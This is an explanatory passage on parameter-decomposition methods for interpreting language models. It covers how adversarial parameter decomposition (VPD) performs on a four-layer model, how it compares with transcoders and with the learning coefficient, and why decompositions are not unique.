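Random factors can miss harmful combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues applied SPD's approach to language models, they found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal made the output worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also trains against factors chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

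Others had applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The 24 matrices they decomposed contain about 28 million of those parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these were important for each token.

The table below gives the model's loss when it runs on different selections of pieces. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached that loss.

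| Weights | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random factors | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces with importance above zero therefore perform only as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. The 0.23 increase in loss means that the probability of the correct next token is typically about 20% lower, so an explanation based on these pieces may leave out much of what the model learned later.

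The decomposition also has only limited robustness to adversarial removal of factors. When a search chose the factors whose removal would do the most harm, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to an adversary is desirable. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Their total is typically about 0.1 in size, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones can raise it to about 0.5, even though the circuits could still be unimportant in practice. To limit such selective removal, they make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of inputs when they evaluate the decomposition.

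The researchers compared VPD with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. With each method's standard training, VPD reproduced the model more accurately for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained for. To compare how coherent the parts were, they showed a language model several texts that activated the same part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's parts scored about as well as those of transcoders with standard training.

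VPD also found mechanisms that studying single attention heads would have missed. Two pieces of the second layer's query and key matrices together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing their interaction eliminated this attention in every second-layer head where it had been moderate or strong.

To test whether they could edit the model by hand, Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its output direction so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", a surprised face. The edit worked, but a small correction to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, had fewer side effects than the hand edit. When trained on only ten examples, the correction had fewer side effects on nearby text but not on the dataset as a whole. The researchers say they deliberately chose a favourable case. Even so, the edit tested a prediction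 about what changing particular weights would do, which the experiments with the interaction basis never did.

It isn't clear whether VPD works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) claims that on larger models VPD's components are uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing. But the paper proposes a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### What the learning coefficient averages away

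λ summarises the redundancy over a whole dataset in one number. Wang and colleagues could restrict it to one kind of text, but they had to choose the text. SPD and VPD need no such choice, because they learn the components and the inputs that use them at the same time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* says that singular learning theory partly inspired the method, and describes SPD as an approximate measure of redundancy on different parts of the data.

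The methods count different kinds of redundancy, though. λ depends on the effect of small changes to the weights, while SPD counts a piece as redundant only if it can be removed entirely. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, x − 10w), where w = 1 and x is always between 0 and 1. The neuron is always off, and small changes to w leave it off, so w adds nothing to λ. But removing w would turn the neuron on. SPD would need to give this weight an importance of at least 0.1, because the neuron can fire once less than a tenth of the weight is left.

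The size of a decomposition also differs from the effective parameter count. In the second layer of the language model, VPD uses 386 pieces for attention and 462 for the neurons. Each piece takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix or 3,840 in a neuron matrix, so together they take about 2.4 million numbers, compared with the layer's 7.1 million weights. The 2.4 million isn't an estimate of 2λ, because the pieces reproduce the model only approximately and may contain redundancy. On average, only 19 of the pieces are important for a given token, and these take at most about 73,000 numbers, or 1% of the layer's weights. The reduction to 1% is probably more useful for interpretation, because someone explaining a particular output has to examine only a few pieces.

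### When several decompositions fit

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that activation methods don't provide a canonical way to factor a model into a small set of mechanisms, and gives this as a reason to decompose the weights. But decomposing the weights doesn't by itself give a unique answer. If we put the pieces' u vectors in the columns of a matrix U and their v vectors in the columns of V, then $W = UV^\top$. As with the matrices of an attention head, we can change U and V without changing their product, which splits W into different pieces with the same sum. The faithfulness loss is the same for all of these splits, so the choice between them depends on the other losses.

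Sparse data can determine which way to split the weights. Suppose W is the 2 by 2 identity matrix and passes on two features, only one of which is active at a time. If each piece handles one feature, each input needs only one piece, whereas rotating the pieces by 45 degrees means every input needs both. The penalty on importance therefore favours one piece per feature. The interaction basis couldn't distinguish between these splits when the features were equally strong.

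If both features are active on every input, both splits need two pieces and neither is better. The rank-50 component that SPD found was similarly ambiguous. Its 50 pieces had no preferred directions, so another run could have produced 50 different ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider this a problem because the pieces are always active together and their sum is fixed. Grouping them into one component removes the ambiguity but leaves a large matrix to explain.

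A piece can also combine two unrelated jobs that are never needed at the same time. The penalty on importance doesn't encourage splitting such a piece, because the split wouldn't reduce the number of active pieces. VPD therefore adds a penalty of about s log₂(1 + s) for a piece that is important on s tokens in a batch. The penalty is about 4,484 for one piece that is important on 500 tokens, but about 3,986 in total for two pieces that are important on 250 tokens each, so it encourages the split. Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical motivation for this formula but chose it largely by experiment, and they say there is no principled general measure of how simple a piece is. The decomposition that counts as shortest therefore depends partly on their choice of formula.

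Directions that are free on all the data cause another tie that these penalties don't break. In the earlier example with two neurons that both copy x, the output is ux + vx with u = v = 1. We can treat the weights (1, 1) as a single piece, or split them into (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The piece (−1, 1) never affects the output, so only (2, 0) is important. Both neurons produce the output in the first decomposition, but only the first neuron does in the second. Both decompositions use one important piece on every input, and in both the output stays the same under every removal that SPD allows.

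APD would select (1, 1), because its simplicity loss penalises the length of active components and (2, 0) is longer. But rescaling the neurons could reverse this result without changing the function. Merging the two neurons before decomposing the weights would remove the tie. So, at least in this example, parameter decomposition is not a substitute for removing the redundancy that λ measures.

The results are stable in some respects. SPD recovered the pentagon's features with different random seeds. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to VPD from half to four times the usual number, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of active parts in the transcoders grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. VPD therefore doesn't split the model more finely just because more pieces are available,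 but the pieces it uses may not be the same each time.

Even with a fixed decomposition, researchers can arrive at different explanations of the same output. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the language model closes the bracket in "< u , v >". They found 14 pieces that were enough to predict the closing bracket when they removed everything else. But the prediction failed completely when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to leave in, and an explanation that survived this test needed far more pieces. The 14 pieces do identify some of the main steps, since removing two of them from the full model lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how well an explanation should withstand an adversary, and so how long it should be.
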